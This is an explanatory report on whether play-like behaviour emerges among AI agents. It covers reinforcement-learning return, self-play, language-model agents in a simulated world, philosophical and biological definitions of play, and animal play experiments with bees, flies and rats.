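# Play-like behaviour in multi-agent AI systems: whether it emerges, how, and how to recognise it

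## What it means for an AI agent's behaviour to serve no goal

Play-like behaviour in multi-agent AI systems is behaviour by artificial agents in a shared environment that meets the observable criteria of play. Biologists have long studied play in animals. A much newer question is whether software agents together start to do anything similar when no one directs them and they have nothing further to gain. Much of the evidence on this comes from research with other aims.

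The question concerns what agents do. Behaviour alone does not settle whether a machine enjoys any of it. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), a study of a language-model agent alone on a simulated island, makes the same distinction. Its criteria identify forms of behaviour and leave open whether the machine has fun.

The words "nothing further to gain" cause most of the difficulty. People build artificial agents to pursue goals, so calling any of their behaviour purposeless first requires knowing where those goals come from.

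### Reward and return

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes an environment and acts on it, over and over. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is just a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to more. The sum that training tries to raise is the return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far off it is:

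G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ can be read as the chance that the interaction will still be running a step from now. At γ = 0 the agent is "myopic" and only the immediate reward counts. In Murphy's worked example, γ is 0.99 and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of a path. At the start, that reward is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it, and 0.84 if it takes 17.

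The discount factor, γ, can affect whether play-like behaviour survives training. If a robot in a maze spins round twice on its way to the exit, discounting makes the spins lower its return, so training will tend to remove them. With γ at 1 and no deadline, the spins neither raise nor lower the reward the robot collects, so they may survive as reward-neutral behaviour. By choosing γ, a designer therefore sets how much idle activity lowers the return, even if they never considered play.

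The return also gives a fairly exact meaning to "serving the assigned goal", where the assigned goal is the one set by a designer, a reward or a prompt. An act serves that goal if the agent can expect a higher return with it than without it. An observer cannot tell this from the reward at the moment of the act. For example, dragging a box across a room may bring no reward for a hundred steps and then let the agent climb over a wall. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value; at 0.95, it keeps less than one percent. In training, the same dragging could therefore be well worth learning for an agent with γ = 0.99 and nearly pointless for one with γ = 0.95.

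### Several agents, and what "self-play" names

Multi-agent reinforcement learning uses rewards to train several agents in a shared environment. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a general set-up in which each agent receives its own partial observation and chooses an action, the environment changes in response to their combined actions, and each agent then gets its own reward. Cooperating agents may share a single reward. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss.

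In a multi-agent environment, conditions keep changing for each agent because the others are learning too. This makes it harder to identify behaviour that serves no goal. An agent might learn a feint that beats an early opponent and keep using it long after that opponent has learned to ignore it. Someone who saw only the end of training could mistake the feint for behaviour that never had a purpose.

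Self-play is a form of this training in which the agent competes with copies or past versions of itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 without any data from human players. It played 80 percent of its training games against its own latest version and 20 percent against older ones. The older opponents were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent becomes so specialised in beating its immediate predecessor that it forgets how to play against other opponents. Whenever the current agent beat an old version, the training program lowered that version's score, so that opponents the agent could no longer learn from dropped out of use.

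"Play" in "self-play" has the same sense as in "play a match", so the term does not imply the kind of play that researchers study in kittens. The technique is also used outside games. For example, *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses self-play as a training method in work on drones that catch a moving target in a net.

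A program can play a game well without being playful, though the same English verb covers both. A Go program places its stones where it does because training rewarded winning, so measured by return, every move serves a goal. Even a surprising move is poor evidence of play. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) opens with the best-known example, the 37th move of the second game between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo put a stone in a largely empty part of the board when convention called for strengthening the corners. Many viewers thought it was a mistake. Sedol left the room, came back and studied the board for 15 minutes, and a fellow champion later called the move beautiful. The move looked free, even capricious, but it set up the sequence that won the game.

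A Go program that has already secured the win may have several winning moves available. Its choice among them does not affect its reward, but the same would be true if it chose by coin flip. Behaviour that serves no assigned goal could therefore count as play, but only if it also meets the other criteria in the formal definitions of play.

### Language-model agents and their scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text, produces more text and stops. To turn it into an agent, developers add a scaffold of prompts, memory files, tools and loops that lets it act and keep acting. Cloos and colleagues call the whole assembly an "agent". In theirs, a controlling program opens each session with the word "Begin" and prompts the model to continue whenever it stops. Every hour the program wipes the model's working context, but a file of past events and a file of general knowledge carry over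 to the next session. The model moves a simulated body with text commands. Without the loop, the agent's behaviour would end when the model finished its reply.

The equation for return barely applies to such an agent while it runs, because the agent receives no reward. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed, and only the text in the agent's context and files changes. Any assigned goal is in the prompt. A task-free run is one in which the scaffold keeps the agent active but the prompt gives no task and no condition of success.

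### Assigned goals, self-set goals and selected functions

An act is instrumental if it serves something further, which for an artificial agent can be an assigned goal, a self-set goal or a selected function. A self-set goal is one the agent adopts during a run without being instructed to. A selected function is the benefit for which evolution or training kept a disposition, whether or not the agent pursues that benefit. Calling behaviour non-instrumental conveys little unless one specifies which of these it fails to serve.

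When a kitten chases a string across the floor, nobody has set it the task. It may well be trying to catch the string, and each swipe of its paw serves that aim, but the chase as a whole leads to nothing else the kitten is after. It cannot eat the string, and after catching it will often let go and start again. The chase may still have a function. Gajdoš Kmecová, Pet'ková and colleagues (2021), in *Are These Cats Playing?*, report that observers typically recognise play with objects by its lack of immediate benefit, and that biologists widely credit play with training movement, cognition and social skill. *Making fetch happen*, which examines fetching in pet cats and dogs, cites the belief that object play in cats rehearses the inborn movements of hunting. If that is right, natural selection kept the chasing because kittens that chased grew into better hunters, without any kitten needing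 to have hunting in mind.

*A Descriptive Methodology for Studying the Ontogeny of Object Play*, a paper on dogs, calls the functions of play "elusive" and doubts that a single one could cover such varied behaviour. Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues note that hunger makes cats take an interest in large toys they otherwise neglect. Some play with toys may therefore be closer to real hunting than it appears.

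ChatGPT developed a similar habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited, the training reward meant to encourage that personality favoured answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. Mentions then rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it.

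So a user who has never chosen the Nerdy personality asks about a software bug and reads about a little goblin in the code. The user did not ask for a goblin, and nothing suggests that the model aimed to mention one. This is an inference, since OpenAI does not discuss the model's goals, but the reward explains the habit without any such aim. Training rewarded the habit only under the Nerdy prompt, and it spread to everything else. This is perhaps similar to a cat pouncing on string, using a behaviour that evolved for catching mice.

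A verbal tic is far from play, but it shows how little we can conclude from finding a selected function. Training has shaped nearly everything a trained system does, and with some effort one can often work out what a habit was once good for. If that were enough to rule out play, it would rule out the kitten's play too. To judge whether behaviour serves no goal, it is more useful to check whether it serves an assigned or self-set goal, and to investigate its function separately.

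When agents set their own goals, whether their behaviour serves a goal can depend on how much of it one examines. One of the challenges that agents on the simulated island set themselves was to reach a height of 30 units, a figure with no significance in that world. Each block an agent stacks helps it reach that height, but reaching the height may serve no further goal.

### Degrees of "without human direction"

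In Grupen's usage, every decision of a self-play system is "emergent", because people supply only the algorithm, the rules and the objective, and the system learns the rest in training. (The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first trained on records of human games. Grupen describes AlphaGo as learning from scratch, which fits its successor, AlphaGo Zero.) This definition is broad enough to include the 37th move and almost anything else a game-playing system does. For play, it helps to ask more narrowly whether people rewarded or prompted the behaviour, and whether the model could have read about it.

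Reward can direct a habit that nobody intended, as it did when OpenAI's staff rewarded goblins without wanting them. Reward can also direct behaviour indirectly. Agents trained on hide-and-seek earn nothing for building, but they learn to barricade themselves with boxes because it helps them stay hidden, which is rewarded.

Prompting is a matter of degree, ranging from an explicit order to play to the single word "Begin", which gives almost no direction. The island agents fell somewhere in between. Their prompts named no task, but a file in their workspace described them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that file, and with a shorter system prompt, to see how much the behaviour depended on such prompting. Even then, the world itself acted as a prompt, because its twelve cubes, rock, ring and throwing command made some pastimes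 much more likely than others.

Absence from the training text is the hardest of these to establish, because language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, much of it about games. One island agent arranged ten blocks in a triangle, rolled a rock at them and called the activity bowling. The agent certainly didn't invent the game, which counts against originality but less against play, since children learn most of their games from other children. On this one point, older game-playing agents that learned from scratch by self-play are clearer evidence, because they weren't trained on human writing.

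These questions can have different answers for the same behaviour. Mentioning a goblin in a reply about software is unprompted but rewarded. No instruction mentioned bowling, and it earned no reward on the island, but the idea almost certainly came from text.

### Beside, towards and together

An agent could do everything described so far alone, and each of the island agents did live alone in its own world. Other agents may add nothing to an activity, add something to it, or be necessary for it to happen at all.

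Artificial agents in a group may appear to play together when each would behave the same way alone, like two kittens in one room, each playing with its own string. A solo control tests for this by running the same agent alone in the same world. If the behaviour occurs just as often, the presence of other agents was incidental.

Agents play towards each other when the acts of one are aimed at another and depend on what the other does. Research on cats shows how easily an observer can misjudge this. One definition of social play that Gajdoš Kmecová and colleagues quote counts two cats that use the same toy at once, or within three seconds of each other, though the cats may only be interested in the same toy. The researchers reserve the term "mutual social play" for exchanges in which both sides take part. This excludes a cat stalking another as it would stalk prey, since the other cat may simply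 want to get away. Whether an encounter counts as mutual play can also change as it unfolds. If two cats chase each other, one leaves and the other pounces on it, whether they are still playing together depends on whether the cat that left pounces back or bites. Similarly, an observer can tell very little about whether two artificial agents are playing together from a log that shows A pursuing B but not how B responds.

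Some activities exist only because several parties share the rules. In tag, a touch on the shoulder makes someone "it" only because all the players accept that it does. Software agents often take part in rule-bound activities, but usually a programmer wrote the rules and the environment enforces them, so the agents cannot break them. Agents would give much stronger evidence of sharing a rule if they set it up among themselves, kept to it when nothing enforced it, and treated departures from it as violations. Language-model agents could do this in plain words that anyone can check in the log. For agents without language, an observer would have to infer the rule from how the others respond when one agent breaks it.

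## Competing definitions of play

Shared rules are central to some definitions of play and irrelevant to others. The definitions also disagree about the role of freedom, pleasure and usefulness. They were developed for people and animals, so anyone applying them to machines has to work out which criteria an observer can check and which depend on a claim about the player's motives or experience.

### Huizinga

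The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga argued that much of human culture, from ritual to law, has its roots in play. In *Homo Ludens*, Huizinga (1949) defines play as a free activity that stands consciously outside "ordinary" life as "not serious", yet absorbs the player completely. It involves no material interest and brings no profit. It stays within its own limits of time and place, follows fixed rules in an orderly way, and encourages players to form groups that set themselves apart through secrecy or disguise. A 2022 essay on the book, also titled *Homo Ludens*, quotes a shorter version in which play also has "its aim in itself" and comes with a feeling of tension and joy.

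Huizinga treats freedom as the most important feature of play, and holds that play on command is at best a "forcible imitation" of play. He sets the problem of determinism aside and says that children and animals are free because they play for enjoyment. So his definition doesn't exclude a robot just because its software determines all its movements. He would probably have excluded robots anyway, because he takes the fact that animals play as proof that they are "more than merely mechanical things".

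An observer could check whether a machine's activity has a beginning and an end, keeps to one area, follows a regular order and produces nothing, but absorption and the awareness of not being serious are much harder to check. Huizinga tells of a four-year-old boy who was playing trains, sitting at the front of a row of chairs. When his father hugged him, the boy asked him not to kiss the engine, or the carriages wouldn't think it was real. From a child, that remark is good evidence that he knows he is pretending, but a language model could write the same sentence simply because its training text contained many like it.

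### Caillois

The French sociologist Roger Caillois revised Huizinga's account. His *Man, Play and Games* (1961) lists six features of play. Play is free, since forcing someone to take part changes the nature of the game, as he wrote in an earlier article, *The Structure and Classification of Games*. It is separate from the rest of life, with limits of time and space that the players know in advance. It is uncertain, because nobody can foresee the result. It is unproductive, and Caillois even calls it "an occasion of pure waste", because it creates no goods or wealth, although property may pass between the players. It has rules that temporarily suspend ordinary laws. Finally, it is make-believe, in that the players are aware of a second reality, or of an unreality, as against real life.

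Caillois then sorts games by which of four elements dominates. Agon is competition, as in football or chess. Alea is chance, as in roulette. Mimicry is taking on a role, as a child does when playing pirate, and ilinx is the pursuit of dizziness, as in spinning. He also places games on a scale from paidia, which is exuberant improvisation, to ludus, in which players bind themselves with arbitrary rules and difficulties. A cat tangled in a ball of wool is near the paidia end, and a crossword puzzle is near the ludus end.

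Caillois's six features don't fit all of his categories equally well. He admits that mimicry has hardly any rules beyond keeping up the illusion. He also sees a form of agon in kittens and puppies that knock each other down without hurting each other, "even if rules are lacking". In practice, he accepts more animal behaviour as play than his six features would allow.

Uncertainty is perhaps the easiest of Caillois's six criteria to check in a machine, since an experimenter can run the agents many times and see whether the result varies. Make-believe is among the hardest. An actor and a spy both pretend to be someone else, but Caillois says the spy isn't playing, because he means to deceive. If an AI agent makes false statements under an assumed name, a log of those statements isn't enough to tell whether the agent is more like the actor or the spy.

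### Suits

The philosopher Bernard Suits defines something narrower than play, namely playing a game. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, builds his definition from four elements, which golf illustrates well:

- The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
- The lusory means are the permitted ways of bringing that about, in this case hitting the ball with a club.
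- The constitutive rules prohibit more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in.
- The lusory attitude is the player's acceptance of those rules just so that the activity they make possible can take place.

In short, Suits writes, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The attitude requirement separates games from other activities in which people follow restrictive rules. Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, imagines a man who sees a murderer approaching a sleeping colleague. The man has a loaded pistol but is committed to a rule against killing, so he tries to wrest the murderer's weapon away and gets there too late. He gave up the most efficient means to his goal because of a rule, yet hardly anyone would call this a game. He kept to the rule because he thought killing was wrong, whereas a golfer accepts the ban on carrying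 the ball because it makes golf possible.

An engineer can easily establish that a robot's route is inefficient by measuring how far it departs from the shortest one, but this doesn't explain why the robot takes it. A delivery robot that goes the long way round a flower bed has a goal and uses less efficient means, but its designers may have wanted to protect the flowers. Reiland, in *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, treats the lusory attitude as the part of the definition that makes the attempt voluntary, which brings back the difficulty about freedom.

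Philosophers disagree about whether Suits's definition works even for people. Thomas Hurka has called its conditions "perfectly persuasive", while *On the Concept of a Game* (2011) argues that they are neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Burghardt

Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behaviour, wanted criteria that would work for turtles and fish as well as for dogs and monkeys. People recognise play in a dog largely because the dog acts as they do when they play, and that kind of empathy is little help with a turtle. Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, gives five criteria, and behaviour must meet every one of them in at least one respect:

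1. The behaviour is not fully functional in the form or context in which it occurs. Some of it does not contribute to current survival.
2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or autotelic (done for its own sake).
3. It differs from the serious version of the same behaviour. It may be incomplete, exaggerated, awkward or precocious, or it may have an altered form, order or target.
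4. The animal repeats it in a similar but not rigid form during at least part of its development.
5. It begins when the animal is fed, healthy and free from serious stress and from strong competing drives such as hunger or fear, although mild stress, including boredom, may encourage it.

Pleasure is only one of several alternatives in this list. Burghardt leaves it out of his one-sentence summary because it is hard to establish in animals unlike us.

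Pellis and Pellis, in *Play Behavior*, describe a bias in what researchers count as play. Young cockroaches compete using the movements of a serious fight but without its usual outcomes. Researchers have not counted this as play, though nearly everyone would if two puppies did it. A similar bias could easily lead researchers to recognise play more readily in a robot with a face than in a software agent that appears as a dot on a grid.

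An observer can apply most of the criteria to a machine by substituting a few terms, such as battery charge for food and a robot's working tasks for survival. But Pellis and Pellis note that two of the criteria are hard to apply even to animals, because adults sometimes play in ways that bring an immediate benefit, and moderate stress can encourage play. The observer therefore has to judge how much immediate benefit or stress is too much for a behaviour to count as play.

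The word "reinforcing" in Burghardt's list is also hard to apply to trained machines. In an animal, it suggests that the animal will seek out the activity for itself. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the designer's reward, so on a literal reading much ordinary trained behaviour would meet the criterion. Motive therefore remains the weak point of this definition too, even though the list was designed for creatures that can't report their motives.

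### Sutton-Smith's objection

Brian Sutton-Smith came to doubt that any definition of play would hold. After studying play for more than sixty years and developing three major theories of it, he wrote in *Play Theory* (2008) that something about the nature of play "frustrates fixed meaning".

Sutton-Smith (1997), in *The ambiguity of play*, identified seven "rhetorics", or ways of talking about play, behind the competing theories: fate, power, communal identity, frivolity, progress, the imaginary and the self. Someone who thinks of play as progress will look for learning in a children's game, while someone who thinks of it as power will look at who wins. The activities that count as play vary just as much. A summary of the book on pgpedia, an online reference site, lists daydreaming, playing tricks, watching television, weddings and hang-gliding, among others. It is hard to think of a feature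 that all of these share and that work lacks.

This is a good argument against any claim to have found the essence of play, but it is weaker against a working definition that a researcher adopts for one purpose. Henricks (2008) observes in *The Nature of Play* that scholars of play typically end up with a definition of this kind. Cloos and colleagues did much the same when they judged their island agent by four signatures. But if Sutton-Smith is right, saying that two agents "are playing" means little unless the writer specifies the definition.

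### Two robots and a block

In an invented example, two wheeled robots normally carry blocks to a shelf, a task their training rewarded. One evening there are no deliveries and both batteries are full. One robot picks up a block and drives off, and the other follows. When the follower drops behind, the first robot stops until the follower catches up. Then the follower takes the block and they swap roles. This happens on many evenings, never in quite the same way, and none of it earns a reward.

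The chase comes close to meeting Burghardt's criteria for play. It doesn't help the robots recharge or do their work. It resembles a delivery without the ending, recurs with variations, and starts when both robots are charged and idle. It also seems spontaneous, although an engineer would want to rule out causes such as a leftover test routine.

Huizinga's definition does not settle whether the chase is play. The chase has a certain order and brings no profit, but nothing about it shows that the robots are aware of doing something other than work. Caillois might well recognise its form, since waiting for a slower partner resembles the handicaps he says competitors use to keep a contest equal. It is unclear whether the chase meets his requirements of freedom and make-believe.

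Under Suits's definition, keeping the block could be the prelusory goal, and stopping for a pursuer is certainly a poor way to keep it. But the robots would be playing a game only if they accepted a rule about waiting because it makes the chase possible. They might equally be waiting because their software keeps them within radio range of each other. Suits defines only games, so behaviour that doesn't meet his definition could still be play in a looser sense.

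Changing one fact at a time gives these verdicts:

| | Original case | Reward for holding the block | Low battery | Script fixes the turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huizinga | Undecided | No | Undecided | No |
| Caillois | Form fits, the rest undecided | Depends on whether the reward is a stake or a wage | As in the original case | No |
| Suits | Not shown to be a game | Not shown to be a game | Not shown to be a game | No |
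| Burghardt | Yes, if spontaneous | No for the carrying, perhaps for the waiting | No, if the need is urgent | No |

A reward for holding the block gives the robots something to gain, which is enough for Huizinga to exclude the chase from play. Caillois allows property to change hands, so a reward that one robot gains and the other loses would resemble a gambler's stake. A reward supplied by the designers would be more like a wage, making the activity look more like work. Suits mentions professionals who play for money and doesn't deny that they are playing, so the reward alone doesn't change his verdict. By Burghardt's criteria, carrying the block now has a function, which counts against calling it play. Waiting, however, lowers a robot's return, because the robot would hold the block for longer if it drove away. Further training would therefore tend to remove the waiting.

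The low battery matters only under Burghardt's definition, and only if low charge affects the robots as hunger affects an animal, by sending them to look for a charger. Under that definition, the chase might still count as play at 40 percent charge, but it would not at 3 percent with the charger in sight. The other definitions set no such limit. Suits describes a golfer so devoted to golf that he leaves his wife and six children destitute, and insists that golf is still a game even when it has taken over the man's life.

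Scripting the turns is the only change that disqualifies them as play under every definition. Huizinga excludes play to order, and Caillois excludes activity that is neither free nor uncertain. Suits requires a player to accept the rules, which a robot can hardly do if its program leaves it no alternative. Under Burghardt's criteria, the turns are no longer spontaneous, and if the script replays them exactly, they are also rigid. A trained policy can be just as deterministic as a script, but a programmer chose the scripted turns and nobody chose the original ones. Someone watching the robots might be unable to tell the difference without reading the code.

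### Function, rules and pleasure

Huizinga complained that biological theories of play all assume it "must serve something which is not play". He argued that nature could have supplied any of the benefits they propose through mechanical exercises, so those benefits don't explain why playing is fun. Karl Groos, whose book on animal play appeared in the 1890s, took nearly the opposite view, that play exists so that animals can perfect the instincts they will need.

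The best argument for Groos's side is that play uses time and energy, which would be puzzling if it never brought any benefit. The strongest objection is that the benefits have been hard to find. Burghardt reports that for a long time experiments had confirmed few of them. Pellis and Pellis see little evidence that the simplest forms of play improve survival or reproduction, though more complex forms do seem to help rodents develop sexual and social skills.

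The two views can be reconciled because play can have a selected function that the player isn't pursuing, as with the kitten and its string. Even Huizinga accepts that play serves culture, as long as its purpose lies outside immediate material interests. Burghardt's wording, "not fully functional", allows for past and future benefits but excludes behaviour that is only serving its usual function. That seems the most workable position for trained machines too.

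Huizinga insists that all play has rules. He finds one even among puppies, which may bite a partner's ear but not hard. He adds that people are more lenient towards a cheat, who at least pretends to keep the rules, than towards a spoil-sport, who ignores them and so destroys the game for everyone. His claim fits tag and chess very well, but it is harder to apply to the gibbons that Caillois describes, which repeatedly weigh down a branch until it springs back and throws them into the air. It is hard to say what rule a gibbon could break. Huizinga could answer that he set out to describe the higher, social forms of play, but he would then more or less be conceding that simpler play can do without rules. Rules would then be a mark of games and of some social play, and their absence in a group of agents would be only weak evidence that the agents were not playing.

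The disagreement about pleasure is harder to resolve. Huizinga considers fun the essence of play, so he thinks a definition must include it. Burghardt objects on practical grounds that nobody can check whether a turtle is having fun, so requiring fun would make the verdict depend on the observer's sympathies.

Even in people, pleasure can be hard to see. Caillois describes visitors who shriek with fright on fairground rides, come off pale and nauseous, and then hurry to the ticket booth to go again. An observer can take their return as a sign of pleasure. When a trained agent returns to an activity, however, this shows only that something in its training or scaffold leads it there, with or without pleasure. Burghardt's approach is therefore the only one that offers a starting point for studying machines. Huizinga's point about the word "play" is still fair, so this report calls the behaviour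 "play-like" and keeps Burghardt's criteria.

### Exploration, practice, habit, stereotypy and error

Even if the robots' chase meets most of the criteria for play, the robots might instead be exploring, or trying to find something out. A robot might lift, push and drop the block to learn how it behaves, and should do this less once it can predict the results. If the chases continue long after both robots can predict everything the block does, exploring the block is a poor explanation. The robots might still be exploring each other, since a partner that is also learning can stay unpredictable for much longer than a block.

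An agent that practises aims to do better later. A robot practising its grip would keep returning to the grasps it gets wrong, and would have no reason to continue once it had mastered them. The boundary between practice and play is not sharp. Burghardt counts an infant's learning to walk as play, and Caillois notes that ludus normally leads to some special skill. The chase may still be play if the robots become better carriers as a by-product, but if they chase in order to become better carriers, it serves a self-set goal.

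A habit is behaviour left over from something that used to be useful. Perhaps the robots wait for each other because they once had to stay close while carrying heavy loads together. An experimenter could test this by making one robot hang back. A robot waiting out of habit would probably stop as it always does, while a playful one might come back, offer the block or try something else.

Stereotypy is repetitive, nearly unvarying movement with no apparent function, such as the pacing of some caged animals. Burghardt's criteria exclude it by requiring variation and the absence of serious stress. Software can get stuck in loops that are at least as rigid, so if the robots traced the same circle to the centimetre every evening, a loop would be a more likely explanation than play.

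An error is a failure at something the agent is still trying to do. A robot with a jammed gripper may carry a block past the shelf several times because it can't let go, and a second robot may seem to chase it only because both are heading for the same place. Pellis and Pellis describe a similar case in which a gosling running back to its parents bumps into a sibling, and the two tussle briefly before running on. They think the tussle is most likely an accident of the run and that the goslings don't share a motive. A technician could repair the gripper and watch the robots on the following evenings. If they then take the block straight to the shelf, they had been trying to deliver it all along.

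## How play was established in animals, and models of why it evolved

Biologists can arrange an animal's surroundings so that a search for food would look different from play. They can't repair a part of the animal to find out what it was doing, as an engineer could with the robot's gripper. Experiments on bumblebees, fruit flies and rats show how much can be ruled out by changing the surroundings.

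### Bumblebees rolling balls

Researchers who had trained bumblebees to roll balls for a reward noticed by chance that the bees also rolled them without one. Between experiments, some balls lay in the tunnel from the nest to the food, and bees often walked over and rolled them, although they had room to go round. Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do bumble bees play?*, then tested whether ball rolling met Burghardt's five criteria for play.

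In the first experiment, 45 bees could enter an arena for three hours a day over 18 days. A clear path led from the nest to an unlimited supply of sugar solution and pollen. Nine wooden balls lay loose on one side of the path, and the researchers stuck nine more to the floor on the other side. They counted a roll only if the bee approached the ball facing it, got on top and rolled it along the floor for at least 0.4 seconds, which excludes most accidental bumps.

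The bees rolled balls 910 times in total, and individual bees did so between 1 and 117 times. Before their first roll, bees entered the area with loose balls and the area with fixed balls about equally often. Afterwards, they entered the loose-ball area 1,467 times and the fixed-ball area 952 times. Both areas had balls of the same size and colours, so the loose balls probably attracted the bees because they moved.

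The bees do not seem to have been rolling the balls in search of food, although bees do handle flowers to get nectar. The balls never provided any food, and most bees were still rolling them a day or more after they had fed at the feeders. No bee bit a ball or extended its proboscis towards one, as a bee searching a flower would. The bees also did not get faster at rolling with experience, although they do get faster at handling flowers.

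The bees also did not seem to be clearing debris, as bumblebees do in their nests. Clearing should have moved the balls out of the way, but the bees rolled them in all directions, including towards the path, and often kept going after reaching a wall. Mating could explain only the males' behaviour. Males rolled the loose balls in 330 of their 528 contacts with them, but the researchers saw only 16 mating attempts in the whole experiment, all with female bees.

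Exploration should decline once an object is familiar, but the bees' ball rolling increased for a few days before it declined. To test whether bees of any age would show this pattern after meeting their first ball, the researchers gave balls to 13 bees at most three days old and 33 at least ten days old. The young bees averaged 11 rolls each and the older ones 4, so age mattered as well as novelty. Play in many young mammals also increases and then declines.

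A third experiment tested whether rolling is rewarding in itself. On their way to food, 42 bees passed through a chamber that alternated between blue and yellow every 20 minutes. Half the bees found balls only when the chamber was blue, and half only when it was yellow. After two days, each bee chose between a blue chamber and a yellow one, both empty. The bees generally preferred yellow, but they were more likely to choose a colour if they had found balls there (P = 0.026; chance alone would produce an effect at least this large in about 26 of 1,000 such experiments).

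This last result is not conclusive, because the comparison chamber was empty and the bees may have preferred any chamber with objects in it. Their preference for loose over fixed balls in the first experiment makes this explanation less likely, but a chamber with fixed balls would have been a better comparison.

Galpayage Dona and colleagues also accept that the bees may have rolled balls because captivity gave them too little else to do. The behaviour could still count as play, since Burghardt's criteria allow for boredom, but we don't know whether wild bees do anything similar, or whether rolling balls improves a bee's later skill with flowers. The researchers suggest that rolling has "actual hedonic value" for bees. Their colour test shows that balls can reinforce a choice, and pleasure is one possible reason.

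### Fruit flies on a carousel

Rolling a ball exercises a bee's legs, but a fly on a carousel only has to stay on. Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025), in *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, found that some fruit flies avoid a spinning carousel from the start, while others visit it repeatedly and stay for a long time. Averaging over all the flies could easily have hidden this difference.

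Bug Woman London (2023), a blog relaying a *New Scientist* account, describes the set-up. Each fly spent a few days alone in a small arena with food and a carousel, which turned in some arenas and stood still in others. Visits to a spinning carousel lasted up to five minutes. Huetteroth had expected the flies to avoid it completely. The researchers could only wait for flies to get on by themselves, so they needed about seven years of film in total, according to Northumbria University.

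Each fly was alone in the arena, with no mate to court or companion to follow, and could eat without riding. The stationary carousels help to distinguish an attraction to spinning from an attraction to the platform itself. It is harder to rule out that the flies were trying to escape. A fly that climbed on by accident and couldn't get off would also make a long visit, but it would be unlikely to keep coming back. A fly searching for a way out of the arena might come back, but would have little reason to stay for five minutes.

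The biggest open question is what a fly could gain from being spun. Triphan and colleagues say that no one has convincingly explained why any animal seeks out passive movement. They suggest, as a hypothesis for future tests, that exposure to sensations caused by an outside force, rather than by the fly's own movement, might help the fly improve its internal model of its body. If so, riding the carousel has a selected function, and it may also be a form of exploration.

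Later work with balls also suggests that play and exploration are hard to separate in flies. Harvard University's *Fruit Flies Can Be Guided to Interact With a Ball* cites an experiment by Kenichi Iwasaki and colleagues in which fruit flies learned, through repeated contact, to prefer balls that did not move, whereas the bumblebees had preferred moving ones. Harvard reports that the flies' preference weakened when the researchers silenced certain neurons, and describes the behaviour as learning about the balls' physical properties.

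### Rats taught hide-and-seek

Reinhold and colleagues (2019) taught rats a game with roles. *Unsupervised discovery of behaviorally relevant brain states in rats playing hide-and-seek*, a later analysis, describes how four rats learned to play with a human in a room of 30 square metres. When it was a rat's turn to seek, it waited in a closed box while the experimenter hid. The experimenter then opened the box by remote control. When it was the rat's turn to hide, it jumped out of the box and looked for a hiding place. At the end of each round, the experimenter interacted with the rat and carried it back to the box. The rats learned quickly and could take either role.

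The experimenters rewarded the rats with playful contact rather than food, so hunger is a poor explanation. A simple habit of running to the nearest box doesn't explain their behaviour well either. *The neurobiology of play*, a review, cites the finding that rats preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones when hiding but not when seeking. They also called infrequently while hiding, and both behaviours make sense for an animal trying not to be found.

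The rats' quietness and preference for opaque boxes while hiding could equally be signs of fear, since a rat hiding from a predator also keeps quiet and out of sight. The rats did not prefer opaque boxes when seeking, which is evidence against fear of the room in general, but perhaps not against fear of a person coming to find them. Reinhold and colleagues also recorded intense activity in the prefrontal cortex, which varied with the events of the game and with the rat's role. This suggests that the rats' brains distinguished hiding from seeking, but they might also distinguish between two tasks that were not play.

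Of the three experiments, this one gives the weakest evidence of spontaneity, because people taught the rats what to do. A rat might hide only to get contact with the experimenter, as it might press a lever for food. An experimenter could test this by withholding the contact and seeing whether the rat still hides. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because the contact may be part of what makes the game worth playing.

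### Signals, handicaps and hard bites

Play between animals is harder to recognise because a play fight uses many of the movements of a real one. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson took up this problem in the 1950s, after watching young monkeys at a zoo nip each other without fighting. He argued that they could do so only if they exchanged some signal meaning "this is play". The nip resembles a bite but lacks the usual meaning of a bite. Biologists now use the term "play signal" for an act by which an animal tells its partner that what follows is not serious.

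The best-known play signal is the bow, in which a dog lowers its front legs and keeps its rump in the air. Marc Bekoff found that young dogs, wolves and coyotes bow during play as well as at the start of it. They bow especially often just before or after a bite with a rapid shake of the head, which a partner could easily mistake for an attack. This timing is better evidence that the bow is a signal than its friendly appearance is. Evidence that partners respond differently to the same bite with and without a bow would be stronger still.

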